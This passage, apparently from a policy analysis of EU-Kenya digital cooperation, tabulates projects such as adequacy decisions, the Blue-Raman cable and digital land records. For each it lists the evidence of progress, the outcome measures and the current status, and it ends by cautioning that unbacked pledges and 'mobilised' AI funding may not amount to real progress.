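| EU adequacy decision | A published draft | The decision in the EU's Official Journal | Talks finished, no draft found |
| Kenyan adequacy decision | A published draft or consultation | A signed, published decision | Talks finished, no draft found |
| Aerial fibre | A construction contract and a list of sites | Monthly data traffic at each site | €15 million announced |
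| Blue-Raman extension | A contract with a cable supplier and a landing site in Kenya | Traffic on the cable | €37 million reported |
| Digital Transformation Centre | A contract with a budget for each activity | Supported firms and services that still operate a year later | €10 million announced |
| Digital land records | A contract and a list of areas | Owners who can check their titles online | €12 million announced |
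| Digital identity | A chosen use, such as checking diplomas | Credentials that the other side's institutions accept | Technical work agreed |
| Business matchmaking | A list of matched firms | Contracts between them | Launched |

Another promise to connect 3,000 schools and clinics would not be progress unless it came with a contractor or a list of sites. A large sum "mobilised" for AI might not be progress either, because it could consist mostly of loans or of investments that companies had already planned.
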